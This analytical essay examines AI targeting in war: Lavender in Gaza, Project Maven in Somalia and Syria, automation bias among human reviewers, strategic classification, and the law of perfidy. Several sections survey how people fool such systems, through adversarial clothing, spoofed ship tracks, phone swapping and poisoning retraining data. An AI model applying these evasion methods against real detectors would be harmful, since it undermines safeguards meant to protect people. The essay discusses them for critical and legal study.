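The list may also have contained civilians. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its members used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. An analyst who wrongly lists one rescue worker endangers that person, but a program trained on many such mistakes learns that communicating like a rescue worker is a sign of militancy, and raises the scores of others who do so.

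Loose labels affect the 90% figure too. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. The ICRC's test is whether a person has a lasting combat role, and even the broader American test is whether he belongs to the armed group. The proportion of lawful targets in the sample could therefore have been well below 90%. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since even for a sample of 300 it would be only three or four percentage points either way.

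The figure would also have changed when officers moved the threshold. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in civil defence workers and police. Suppose that 90% of the first 20,000 people on a list are militants, and that a lower threshold adds 17,000 more, of whom 60% are. The share for the whole list falls to 76%, even though the program and its recorded test result are unchanged. An officer who can change the threshold whenever targets run out has as much discretion as one with no preset threshold, which counts against Vestner's expectation that preset levels of probability will make the law more objective.

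Official reports of deaths can add further errors to the labels. After an American air strike near El Buur in Somalia on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported. According to Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon's investigation found that the operators had followed standard procedures. If a developer had used the first announcement to label the drone footage, the woman and child would have been recorded as correctly identified fighters, and a developer with only the official record would have had no way to notice the error. There is no public evidence that Lavender or any American program learned from such labels.

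In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported a similar complaint from an Israeli intelligence source, who said that people in Gaza were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". They also reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army said the figures were incorrect. A program tested against records that overcount dead fighters will appear more accurate than it is. The American method of counting the dead in signature strikes had the same problem.

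### Why reviewers agree with the machine

A human reviewer is supposed to catch such errors, but people tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though correct instruments in front of them contradicted it.

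Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, identified it as an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% in their first answers to about 50% in their final answers, no better than chance.

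These participants were volunteers playing a memory game, and real targeting software presumably does better than chance. Deferring to a good program can be sensible. If a program is right 90% of the time, a reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the program is right in about 79% of their disagreements. A reviewer who always overruled it would make the results worse. Review therefore adds most when the reviewer has evidence that the program lacks, such as live video or a report from a neighbour, and enough time to use it.

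Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a program. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore help, but a short course could leave officers with the level of knowledge at which over-reliance is most likely.

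Lavender's reviewers had little opportunity to use good judgement. They said the army essentially asked them to treat the program's output as an order. Automation bias is therefore an incomplete explanation, because an officer ordered to accept a result may do so without trusting it. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". One person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need roughly 18 years of full-time work at an hour each. By shouting for more targets, as B. described, superiors had in effect chosen the shorter review.

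According to B., most errors arose when a suspect had given his phone to someone else. The remaining check could catch this only if the new user was female. The reviewer would stop on hearing the voice of the suspect's wife, for example, but the voice of his son or older brother would pass the check.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that nobody has time in war to investigate every junior militant, so an army has to accept some mistakes. This argument is partly about what is feasible, and the law does allow for a shortage of time. But a junior militant at home is usually a less urgent threat than an attacker at the gate, and the army created part of the shortage by adding tens of thousands of junior men to the list. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the US Congress in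 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

### Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven, an American programme, began with simpler labels, using computer vision software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, writes that the wider project was also meant to combine data from many sensors, track targets and analyse people's patterns of life. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew because of protests over its role, and the software company Palantir took its place. Much of Shabibi's account draws on a 2026 book, *Project Maven*, by the journalist Katrina Manson.

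American forces introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars that November, compares Somalia in the two years before and after the software's introduction. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The table adds deaths per strike, calculated from the first two rows.

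| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

More strikes explain only part of the increase in deaths, because deaths per strike also rose by about a third. But other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the near-certainty standard for strikes there. The "before" period therefore already includes several months under the looser rules. Trump's administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more mistakes without any software.

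The article acknowledges these other causes, and says that secrecy over which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions about AI's role almost impossible. The comparison also counts all civilian deaths together, so it cannot show how many were due to misidentification. It is still useful against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, because the available figures got worse.

Even the number of deaths is disputed. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, the woman and child near El Buur, from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. But its internal documents recorded seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone, according to The Intercept (2020).

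The limit of the software's role is clearer in an attack in Syria. One night in October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound, and the people watching missed the labourers' vehicle. Shabibi reports that Maven detected it and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and never released the results of a second review.

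Maven correctly detected a vehicle. To justify an attack, however, someone had to conclude that the people inside were fighters or were about to threaten the raid, and detecting a vehicle does not show either. If Barakat's account is true, that conclusion was the fatal error. The software still mattered, because without it the Americans might never have noticed the men. A detection can also imply that a vehicle is hostile. When a system meant to find enemies draws a box around a car during a raid, a commander may find it hard to see the car as ordinary traffic.

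According to Bot Mutiny, Manson found that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, where the military had gathered thousands of hours of drone footage to train the first models. They are also about eight years old, and computer vision has improved greatly since. A better detector would have found the labourers' vehicle more reliably, but it would not have provided any more information about the men inside.

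The US military rarely connects Maven with a particular strike, but in February 2024 US Central Command's chief technology officer said the software had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in the strikes in Iraq, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His death does not show that Maven misidentified a target, since he may have been near one it had identified correctly.

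### Could software reduce misidentification?

Imperfect software can still be an improvement, given how often people misidentified targets in Afghanistan without it. Soldiers are often tired, frightened or angry. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Grief and fatigue do not affect a program, so it applies the same criteria to the last file of a night shift as to the first.

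AI could help most with mistakes about what is visible. In Uruzgan, a program could have shown the analysts' warning about children on every screen at once. In Kabul, software could have compared Zemari Ahmadi's stops with a list of aid offices. The ability used to pick out a vehicle near Barisha could also be used to pick out a child walking into a courtyard.

Programs of this kind would look for reasons not to attack. A false alarm would then usually delay an attack rather than kill someone. If the program missed a child, the crew would be no worse off than without it, provided they kept looking for themselves. The 1999 experiment suggests they might not, since students with an aid overlooked events that it didn't flag.

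The case for AI is much weaker when it is used to decide who belongs to an armed group. Better software can match people more closely to a list of suspected militants, but it can't correct errors in the list. Armies may also use the time they save to attack more people. RUSI accepts that AI could refine targeting, but concludes that Israel's use of it in Gaza has been more about speed than accuracy. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but a general statement by the supplier is not evidence that the technology reduces mistakes.

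An armed force could test the claim. It would record the software's output, the threshold, the evidence the reviewer saw, the length of the review and the decision for every person its staff considered attacking, including those they spared. Investigators who did not know whether the software was used would then establish who the dead were. The force could randomly assign non-urgent cases to teams with and without the software, so that a change in the rules of engagement would affect both equally.

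To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misidentification from 10% of strikes to 5%, the test would need about 435 strikes in each group. Airwars counted 217 in Somalia over the four years. Researchers would have to report the total number of mistakes as well as the rate. If software halves an army's error rate from 10% to 5% but the army makes 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of times it attacks the wrong person rises from 10 to 15.

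US Africa Command stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and its assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so the public record of its air strikes in Somalia is becoming less detailed. It had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the beginning of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

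## How can people deceive a system that classifies by behaviour?

An error rate measured on last year's records holds only if people still behave as they did last year. Fighters who learn that an enemy is studying their phones, journeys or companions have good reason to behave differently. They may stop doing what the enemy looks for, adopt civilian habits, or make other people look like fighters, and which of these they choose affects who is likely to be hurt.

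### Hiding, imitating and shifting suspicion

A fighter who hides a telltale habit mainly deprives the enemy of a target, though hiding it is inconvenient. A Taliban spokesman told VICE that the group could not communicate freely by phone or internet around American and NATO forces, so it passed commanders' messages by hand. Other sources said that commanders changed their SIM cards every eight hours. That may have defeated the tracking of a single card, but it could also have made the commanders easier to detect with SKYNET, an NSA program that treated frequent SIM changes as a sign of a courier.

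Swapping phones or SIM cards moves the danger to whoever ends up with them. In 2014 The Intercept quoted a former drone operator who said that Taliban members sometimes put all their SIM cards into a bag at a meeting and each left with a different one. American forces tracking a commander's SIM card might then kill another member of his unit. Other targets did not know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends, spouses and children, which put the borrowers at the same risk even though no one was trying to deceive anyone. Jeremy Scahill, one of the reporters, told Democracy Now! that American forces could locate a phone to within about 30 feet but did not need a human source to confirm who was holding it.

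Imitating civilians endangers them indirectly, by making a harmless appearance less reliable as evidence that someone is harmless. In the First World War, the British navy hid guns on ships that looked like merchant vessels to lure German submarines within range. A submarine captain who knew about these "Q-ships" had less reason to spare a real merchant ship.

Civilians can also imitate those whom an attacker is likely to spare. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. After the war with Iran began in 2026, at least eight commercial vessels in or near the Gulf replaced the destination in their broadcasts with messages such as "CHINA OWNER", AP (2026) reported. Iran had generally avoided attacking ships linked to China. Most of the eight did not fly the Chinese flag, but a ship's flag is weak evidence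 of who owns it, so some of the messages may have been true. Nobody checks the messages in real time, and if enough crews send false ones, they will stop protecting the ships that send true ones.

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, divides deceivers who make something else look like a target into those who want an enemy to hit its own troops, those who want it to hit civilians, and those who do not care what it hits as long as they are spared. In Kwik's historical example of indifference, Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports during the Second World War, presumably to protect British military sites, and German bombs fell on civilian neighbourhoods as a result. A decoy in an empty field can avoid this harm. Russia used up missiles on the wooden rocket launchers that Ukraine built in 2022, but the decoys did not draw fire onto anyone's house.

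A decoy doesn't have to be a real object. In November 2026, an Iranian oil tanker called the Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared to sail past the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the position was very likely false and that the ship may not exist. It had no permanent registration number and no record of earlier voyages.

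False signals can also make a real ship seem threatening. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes suspicious tracks for nearly a hundred naval vessels, most of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021. Satellite images confirmed that the tracks of 15 were false. In June 2021 one track showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to a Russian naval base in occupied Crimea while a live webcam showed the ship at a dock in Odesa. A few days later the destroyer did sail through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. Bjorn Bergman, who wrote the article, warned that a false track could serve as a "justification for an attack". He could not establish who had made the tracks.

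### Why deception differs from error

If a camera system sometimes mistakes a hoe for a rifle by accident, someone who understands this weakness can cause the error on purpose and choose when it happens and who is harmed. The error rate measured on ordinary data is then a poor guide to how often the system will fail.

In the earlier example, a region has 1,000,000 people, 1,000 of them fighters, and a program flags 90% of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians. If most fighters learn what the program looks for and change their habits, it might flag only 20% of them. If they also pass their old phones to villagers, the number of civilians who look suspicious could double.

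| | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| On last year's data | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| After fighters change their habits | 200 | 999 | 17% |
| After they also pass on their phones | 200 | 1,998 | 9% |

A test on last year's data would still give 90% and 0.1%, because the program hasn't changed. People might not notice the problem from the length of the list either, because the list ends up longer than it was at the start, even though it has fewer than a quarter as many fighters on it.

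Some changes in behaviour help the army. Passing messages by hand is slower than phoning, so a group that gives up its phones may organise fewer attacks. But the army can misread a fall in suspicious calls, which might mean that the group is weaker or only that it is more careful.

### Who can afford to change

Computer scientists study a peaceful version of this problem, called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that learns that the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number of books then predicts much less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim for it.

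Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, f, which gives each set of features either 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). The best choice of y is the one that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it makes the change only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants the rule to classify Contestant correctly as it was before the change.

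Suppose a program flags anyone who makes at least 10 night trips a month and accepts everyone else, and the rule is public. A bomb-layer whose group can send someone else on errands can easily give up a trip, but people who need to travel for work lose more by skipping one. The table uses invented numbers for how much each loses per trip given up, and adds a stricter rule that flags anyone with at least 5 trips.

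| Person | Night trips | Cost per trip given up | Flagged at 10 trips? | Flagged at 5 trips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-layer with helpers | 14 | 0.2 | No: gives up 5, at a cost of 1.0 | Yes: escaping would cost 2.0 |
| Farmer who irrigates at night | 15 | 0.5 | Yes: escaping would cost 3.0 | Yes: escaping would cost 5.5 |
| Baker who starts before dawn | 11 | 0.5 | No: gives up 2, at a cost of 1.0 | Yes: escaping would cost 3.5 |
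| Midwife | 6 | 0.5 | No: has nothing to change | No: gives up 2, at a cost of 1.0 |

Under the first rule, only the farmer is left on the list. The stricter rule puts the bomb-layer back on it, but also includes the baker, and the midwife stays off only by turning away two night calls a month.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this side effect the social burden, meaning the average cost of gaining acceptance for people who deserve it. For the three civilians in the table, it rises from 1.33 to 3.33. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, guarding against gaming can make an institution more accurate only if it also raises this burden. They also find that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the burden rises.

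*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies an institution that must apply the same rule to two groups, one of which can change its behaviour more easily than the other. The rule that suits the institution best wrongly rejects some people from the group that finds change harder and wrongly accepts some from the group that finds it easier. The model is meant for settings such as university admissions, where richer families can pay for test preparation. In a war, the armed group may be the one that finds change easier, because it has couriers, spare phones and training.

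Helping the disadvantaged group to change does not always help its members. Hu and colleagues found cases where a subsidy led the institution to change its rule in a way that left both groups worse off. For example, an army might give farmers lamps to carry at night as a sign that they are harmless, then start treating anyone without a lamp as a suspect. A farmer whose lamp broke would be in more danger than before, and a bomb-layer could pass as harmless by stealing a lamp.

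The model fits war badly in one respect, because someone who knew that being flagged could lead to a missile strike would give up far more than a few trips, even if that meant losing work. Civilians who stay on the list probably do so because they do not know which behaviour is flagged or cannot avoid it. For example, a farmer whose canal gets water only at night has to be there at night.

The theory suggests measuring behaviour that people can't easily change without defeating their own purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change many features of a message, but removing the link to harmful software makes the message useless to him. Even when the researchers' estimates of how hard each feature was to change were partly wrong, their method did better than a standard one once there was a little gaming. Similarly, a man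 planting a bomb can leave his phone at home, but he still has to bring the bomb. Evidence about the hostile act itself is therefore harder to fake than evidence about his calls and companions, although he can still make the act look like farming.

The best rule can be very hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for some kinds of cost, but prove that for costs in general even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small adjustments would not improve. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular army's problem might be easier.

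### Fooling a camera

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how US Marines evaded a system that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had built to detect approaching people. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the engineers trained it for six days on Marines walking around. On the seventh day they challenged eight Marines to touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system could recognise people walking, the only behaviour in its training data.

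Scharre warned that the test did not show what AI could do even in 2023, and a system with more varied training might well have detected the somersaulting men. His broader point, that soldiers trying to get past a detector will do things its designers never thought to film, holds up better.

The Marines needed no technical knowledge, but researchers have built adversarial examples, objects or images designed to make a program give a wrong answer. In 2017 a team at MIT printed a plastic turtle that Google's image software identified as a rifle from many angles, with about 90% confidence. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* shows a patterned T-shirt that prevents a detector from recognising its wearer, but only while the whole pattern is in view.

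More recent clothing fools detectors from more angles. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made one outfit that fooled a common person detector 96% of the time in the physical world. It also fooled each of nine versions of the detector with added defences more than 64% of the time. *AdvTiles* (August 2026) reported a camouflage pattern that worked more than 90% of the time from most angles around the wearer, indoors and outdoors. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect on the software. *VFACamou* (2026) measured the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer, and found that its patterns stayed effective outdoors when the wearer changed pose or distance.

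These patterns hide a person but do not disguise what the person is doing. Chang, Zhou and Liang (2026) come closer to disguising the action in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*. They altered recorded movements to fool programs that reduce a body to a moving skeleton of joints and then name the action, such as walking or throwing. Earlier attacks made the movement look unnatural, but theirs kept it natural and still fooled leading programs on two datasets. A bomb-layer would have to perform the altered movement in front of a real camera, which is much harder than changing a recording.

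Success in these experiments does not transfer directly to a battlefield. The researchers could study detectors like the ones they meant to fool, but insurgents can seldom study an enemy's software. In *VFACamou*'s comparison, the performance of one earlier method varied about twelvefold from one detector to another. Distance may also matter, because a pattern that works at the range of a street camera may not be visible to a drone several kilometres away.

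An analyst who watches only the clips that software selects will never see a person it has missed, even though someone looking at the same video would usually see a person in patterned clothes. Human review is more useful against the opposite trick, in which something harmless looks dangerous to the software, because the false alarm reaches the reviewer. An autonomous weapon would have no reviewer to catch the error. Kwik imagines an armed group causing a weapon to mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market, to draw its fire away from the group's own fighters.

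### What an army can do about it

Comparing data from more than one kind of sensor works well for detecting false ship positions. One afternoon in July 2025, outside interference made the tanker Skipper appear to move in circles near an Iranian oil terminal. A few hours later, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), its operators probably began falsifying its position themselves. Satellite radar that night showed no vessel at the Skipper's broadcast position, though a ship 333 metres long should have been clearly visible. Scientific American describes a similar check on a seized tanker whose reported position was off Guyana while images showed it near Venezuela. The article also says officials can ask port agents and ship brokers.

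Such checks take time, and people are harder to check than tankers. Bergman could not test a track that put an American destroyer inside Russian waters, because it was too brief to coincide with any satellite image. Adding thermal cameras does not always prevent clothing from fooling a detector, even though a pattern in visible light does not change body heat. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports clothes that evaded several detectors combining visible and thermal images, in a test with five volunteers and 5,220 pairs of pictures.

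Anomaly checks look for data that no honest source would produce. Bergman found the false warship tracks by noticing a pattern in their messages that real broadcasts lacked. A forger who read his article could try to remove that pattern. Genuine data can also look strange. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) calls the detection of false ship positions "inherently uncertain", and found that a simple search for ships that seem to jump between places flags a great many. Some of these apparent jumps occur because different transmitters use the same placeholder number. The Skipper's record shows why an anomaly is weak evidence of guilt. The ship was apparently both a victim of interference and a source of false signals on the same day.

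An army can also retrain its software on recent data to learn the fighters' new habits. The army then needs newly confirmed examples of fighters, and those it catches are likely to be the slowest to adapt. Retraining also lets the enemy influence the software. Kwik describes how spammers can send a mail filter harmless messages that resemble spam, so that it gradually learns to let real spam through. Fighters who know that an army collects phone records could similarly fill them with misleading examples.

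Each new signature may also catch more civilians. If fighters start switching off their phones and the program starts flagging that behaviour, it will flag civilians who switch theirs off because they fear being tracked and killed by mistake.

The most obvious defence is to keep the criteria secret, and armies generally do. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from a system's decisions, though they accept that some classifiers may need it. An armed group can learn this way because it knows which of its members the enemy has attacked and what they had been doing. Civilians can learn less, since a villager may know of only one neighbour who was killed and have no idea why.

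*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when people have to guess the rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their guess minus the error rate when they respond to the published rule. Small mistakes in the guess can matter a lot, because people tend to change their behaviour only just enough to cross where they think the line is. In experiments with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn from.

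Suppose the cut-off is 10 trips but everyone in the village thinks it is 12. The baker makes 11 trips and believes he is safe, so he changes nothing and stays on the list. Had he known the rule, he would have given up two trips and come off it. If the bomb-layer makes the same mistake, he cuts his trips to 11 and the program catches him too, so secrecy has helped the army. If his group has worked out the real cut-off, he avoids the list just as he would if the rule were public, and secrecy harms only the baker. The price of opacity can therefore be negative, depending on whether fighters or civilians are better at guessing the cut-off.

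An army could keep the workings of its software secret and still tell civilians how to stay safe. Merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz receive some advice of this kind. In September 2026, JMIC (2026), a regional maritime security centre, said vessels in the Gulf of Oman were expected to answer military queries promptly and keep their AIS transponders on unless a security threat prevented it. By then, American forces enforcing the blockade had redirected 115 ships and disabled three.

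Conduct that reassures one armed force can expose a ship to another. The same bulletin listed three attacks on ships in the strait within four days, including one that killed a person aboard the bulk carrier Cape Dao. A captain who leaves the transponder on reveals the ship's position to everyone, including anyone who wants to attack it. Sharma (2026), in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, points out that switching it off does not hide a tanker from radar or satellites, and that the ship may later need proof that it went dark for security, not concealment.

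## When is such deception perfidy, and when is it a lawful ruse?

International humanitarian law lets an army deceive its enemy about almost anything, such as where its troops are or which of its rocket launchers are wooden decoys. The main exception is lying about legal protection. The law requires soldiers to hold their fire when they see a white flag or a man with his hands up, and an attacker who fakes either signal in order to kill them commits perfidy.

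### The elements of perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids perfidy only when it results in an adversary's death, injury or capture. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that the law protects someone, while intending to betray that belief. The article's examples are feigning a truce, surrender, wounds, sickness or civilian status, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

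The same article permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without falsely claiming legal protection. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A crew that hides its gun under branches is using a ruse. If the crew waves a white flag to draw soldiers closer and then shoots them, it commits perfidy. A soldier who surrenders but later panics and grabs a rifle has not committed perfidy if he did not intend to betray anyone when he raised his hands.

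Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, points out in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* that using a white flag to gain time does not breach Article 37 if nobody comes to harm. It still breaches Article 38, which bans improper use of the flag and of emblems such as the red cross, whether or not anyone is harmed. An act can also be perfidy when the person deceived is not the victim. In an example Price takes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, a unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender, then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept it. This is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email.

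The ICRC's draft of Additional Protocol I listed disguising combatants in civilian clothing as perfidy. During negotiations, states changed this to feigning civilian status, because the draft wording might have allowed states to punish guerrillas who were entitled to prisoner-of-war status. Article 44 adds that fighters without uniforms are not acting perfidiously if they carry their arms openly when the article requires it.

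Other statements of the rule differ on the harm required and on whom the deceiver must mislead.

| Source | Harm the deception must cause | Whom the deceiver must mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations, 1907 | Killing or wounding | Not stated; the act must be "treacherous" |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Killing, injury or capture | "An adversary" |
| International Criminal Court (ICC) | Killing or wounding | "One or more persons" |
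| US *Law of War Manual* | Killing or wounding | "Enemy persons" |

The ICC's rule applies in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. For those other conflicts, it uses the term "combatant adversary", which covers anyone fighting for the other side, according to a commentary reproduced by Case Matrix Network. The American manual discusses perfidious attack only for wars between states.

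Lawyers disagree about failed attempts. Suppose a man feigns surrender, shoots at the soldiers who approach him and misses. Article 37 does not mention attempts, so on a strict reading he has not violated it. The ICRC's commentary says the ban covers him anyway, and the *Tallinn Manual* records a split on the question.

Watts (2014), in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, argues that the ban on perfidy lost much of its purpose when a technical definition replaced the general idea of betrayal. Price prefers the definition because soldiers cannot tell in advance what a court will consider treacherous. The narrower rule gives clearer warning, but it leaves more room for argument when a machine is deceived.

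### Can software have confidence?

Suppose an autonomous gun does not fire on a truck because its software misclassifies the truck as an ambulance. The soldiers in the truck then kill the gun's maintenance crew, who are asleep. No person held a false belief about the truck, so it is unclear whether the soldiers invited anyone's confidence.

The *Tallinn Manual* describes a similar case, in which an attacker disguises malicious software as a civilian manufacturer's update for an enemy official's pacemaker. The pacemaker accepts the update, and the attacker later makes it malfunction. Most of the manual's experts considered this perfidy, but the others replied that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

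Price agrees with the minority, arguing that Article 37 concerns an adversary who can hold beliefs and be killed, injured or captured, whereas a computer is an object that follows its program. He adds that the rule exists partly to keep communication between enemies credible so that they can negotiate and surrender, and tricking a pacemaker does not make anyone less willing to trust a white flag. In his view, armies must secure their machines just as they must guard their passwords, which the enemy may lawfully use.

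Price takes most seriously the objection that his rule treats acts with identical results differently. If the official had tapped a button to accept the same update, the attacker would have deceived a person and committed perfidy. Price admits that this looks arbitrary, but replies that the offence lies in the deception, not the death, because the official was already a lawful target.

Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) similarly called autonomous AI's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense "highly limited, if not impossible". Kwik also preferred to read "adversary" as a human being, but accepted that one could treat a weapon as an extension of its user's will. Both then wrote the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) with Samuel White, and it takes the opposite position.

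White, Kwik and Velenczei propose a functional test, under which software relies on a signal of protection if the signal makes it act as the law would require towards someone who really was protected. Their example is a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The enemy's software classifies it as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill people. The intent to betray is that of the people who designed or directed the deception.

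They support this with what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably an army's software respects signs of protection, the more easily an enemy can exploit it. If the law allowed this, armies would have a reason to build software that ignored the signs.

Price's argument about the wording is stronger, especially before the ICC, whose statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly. But his account of the rule's purpose fits pacemakers better than weapons. Accepting an update to a pacemaker does not spare anyone from attack. The gun held its fire because its programmers meant to obey the law, and after the crew's deaths they must decide whether the next version should spare ambulances. One can reasonably say that the attackers invited and betrayed the programmers' confidence.

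The disagreement matters less for recognised emblems. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, argues that misusing them is unlawful whether the deception affects a person or a machine. The misuse may be unlawful even if nobody planned it. Kwik and Wiese imagine defensive software that learns by trial and error that networks posing as the ICRC's are attacked less often. Its operators would lack the intent needed for perfidy, but the misuse would still be a violation. No such rule protects raised hands or a farmer's ordinary behaviour, so the dispute about machines matters most for signs that consist only of conduct.

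### Four deceptions compared

Each deceiver in the table is assumed to kill someone as a result of the deception and to have intended this from the start.

| Deception | If only a person can be the victim | If a machine's reliance counts |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage that hides a fighter from a detector | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse |
| Fighter who walks like a farmer | Perfidy only if it fools a person | Perfidy |
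| False surrender gesture to a drone | Perfidy only if it fools a person | Perfidy |
| Pattern that makes a sensor read "ambulance" | Perfidy only if someone believes the label | Perfidy |

Camouflage is lawful because it does not present the soldier as legally protected. A patterned shirt that stops a detector from recognising a soldier is camouflage, just as leaves are when they hide him from human eyes. Kwik distinguishes this from making the software label the soldier "civilian" or "ICRC", even though the software does not fire in either case. The wearer may not know which label his shirt produces. If he only wanted the software not to recognise a soldier, it would be harder to prove that he meant to abuse legal protection.

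The fighter who walks like a farmer is harder to classify, because he may only want to get home alive. Kwik and Wiese think feigning civilian status purely for defence is probably lawful, by analogy with camouflage. If the fighter carries a hoe past a checkpoint so that he can shoot the guards from behind, he is committing perfidy. A camera would record the same walk in both cases, so only his later actions or evidence of his plan could distinguish them.

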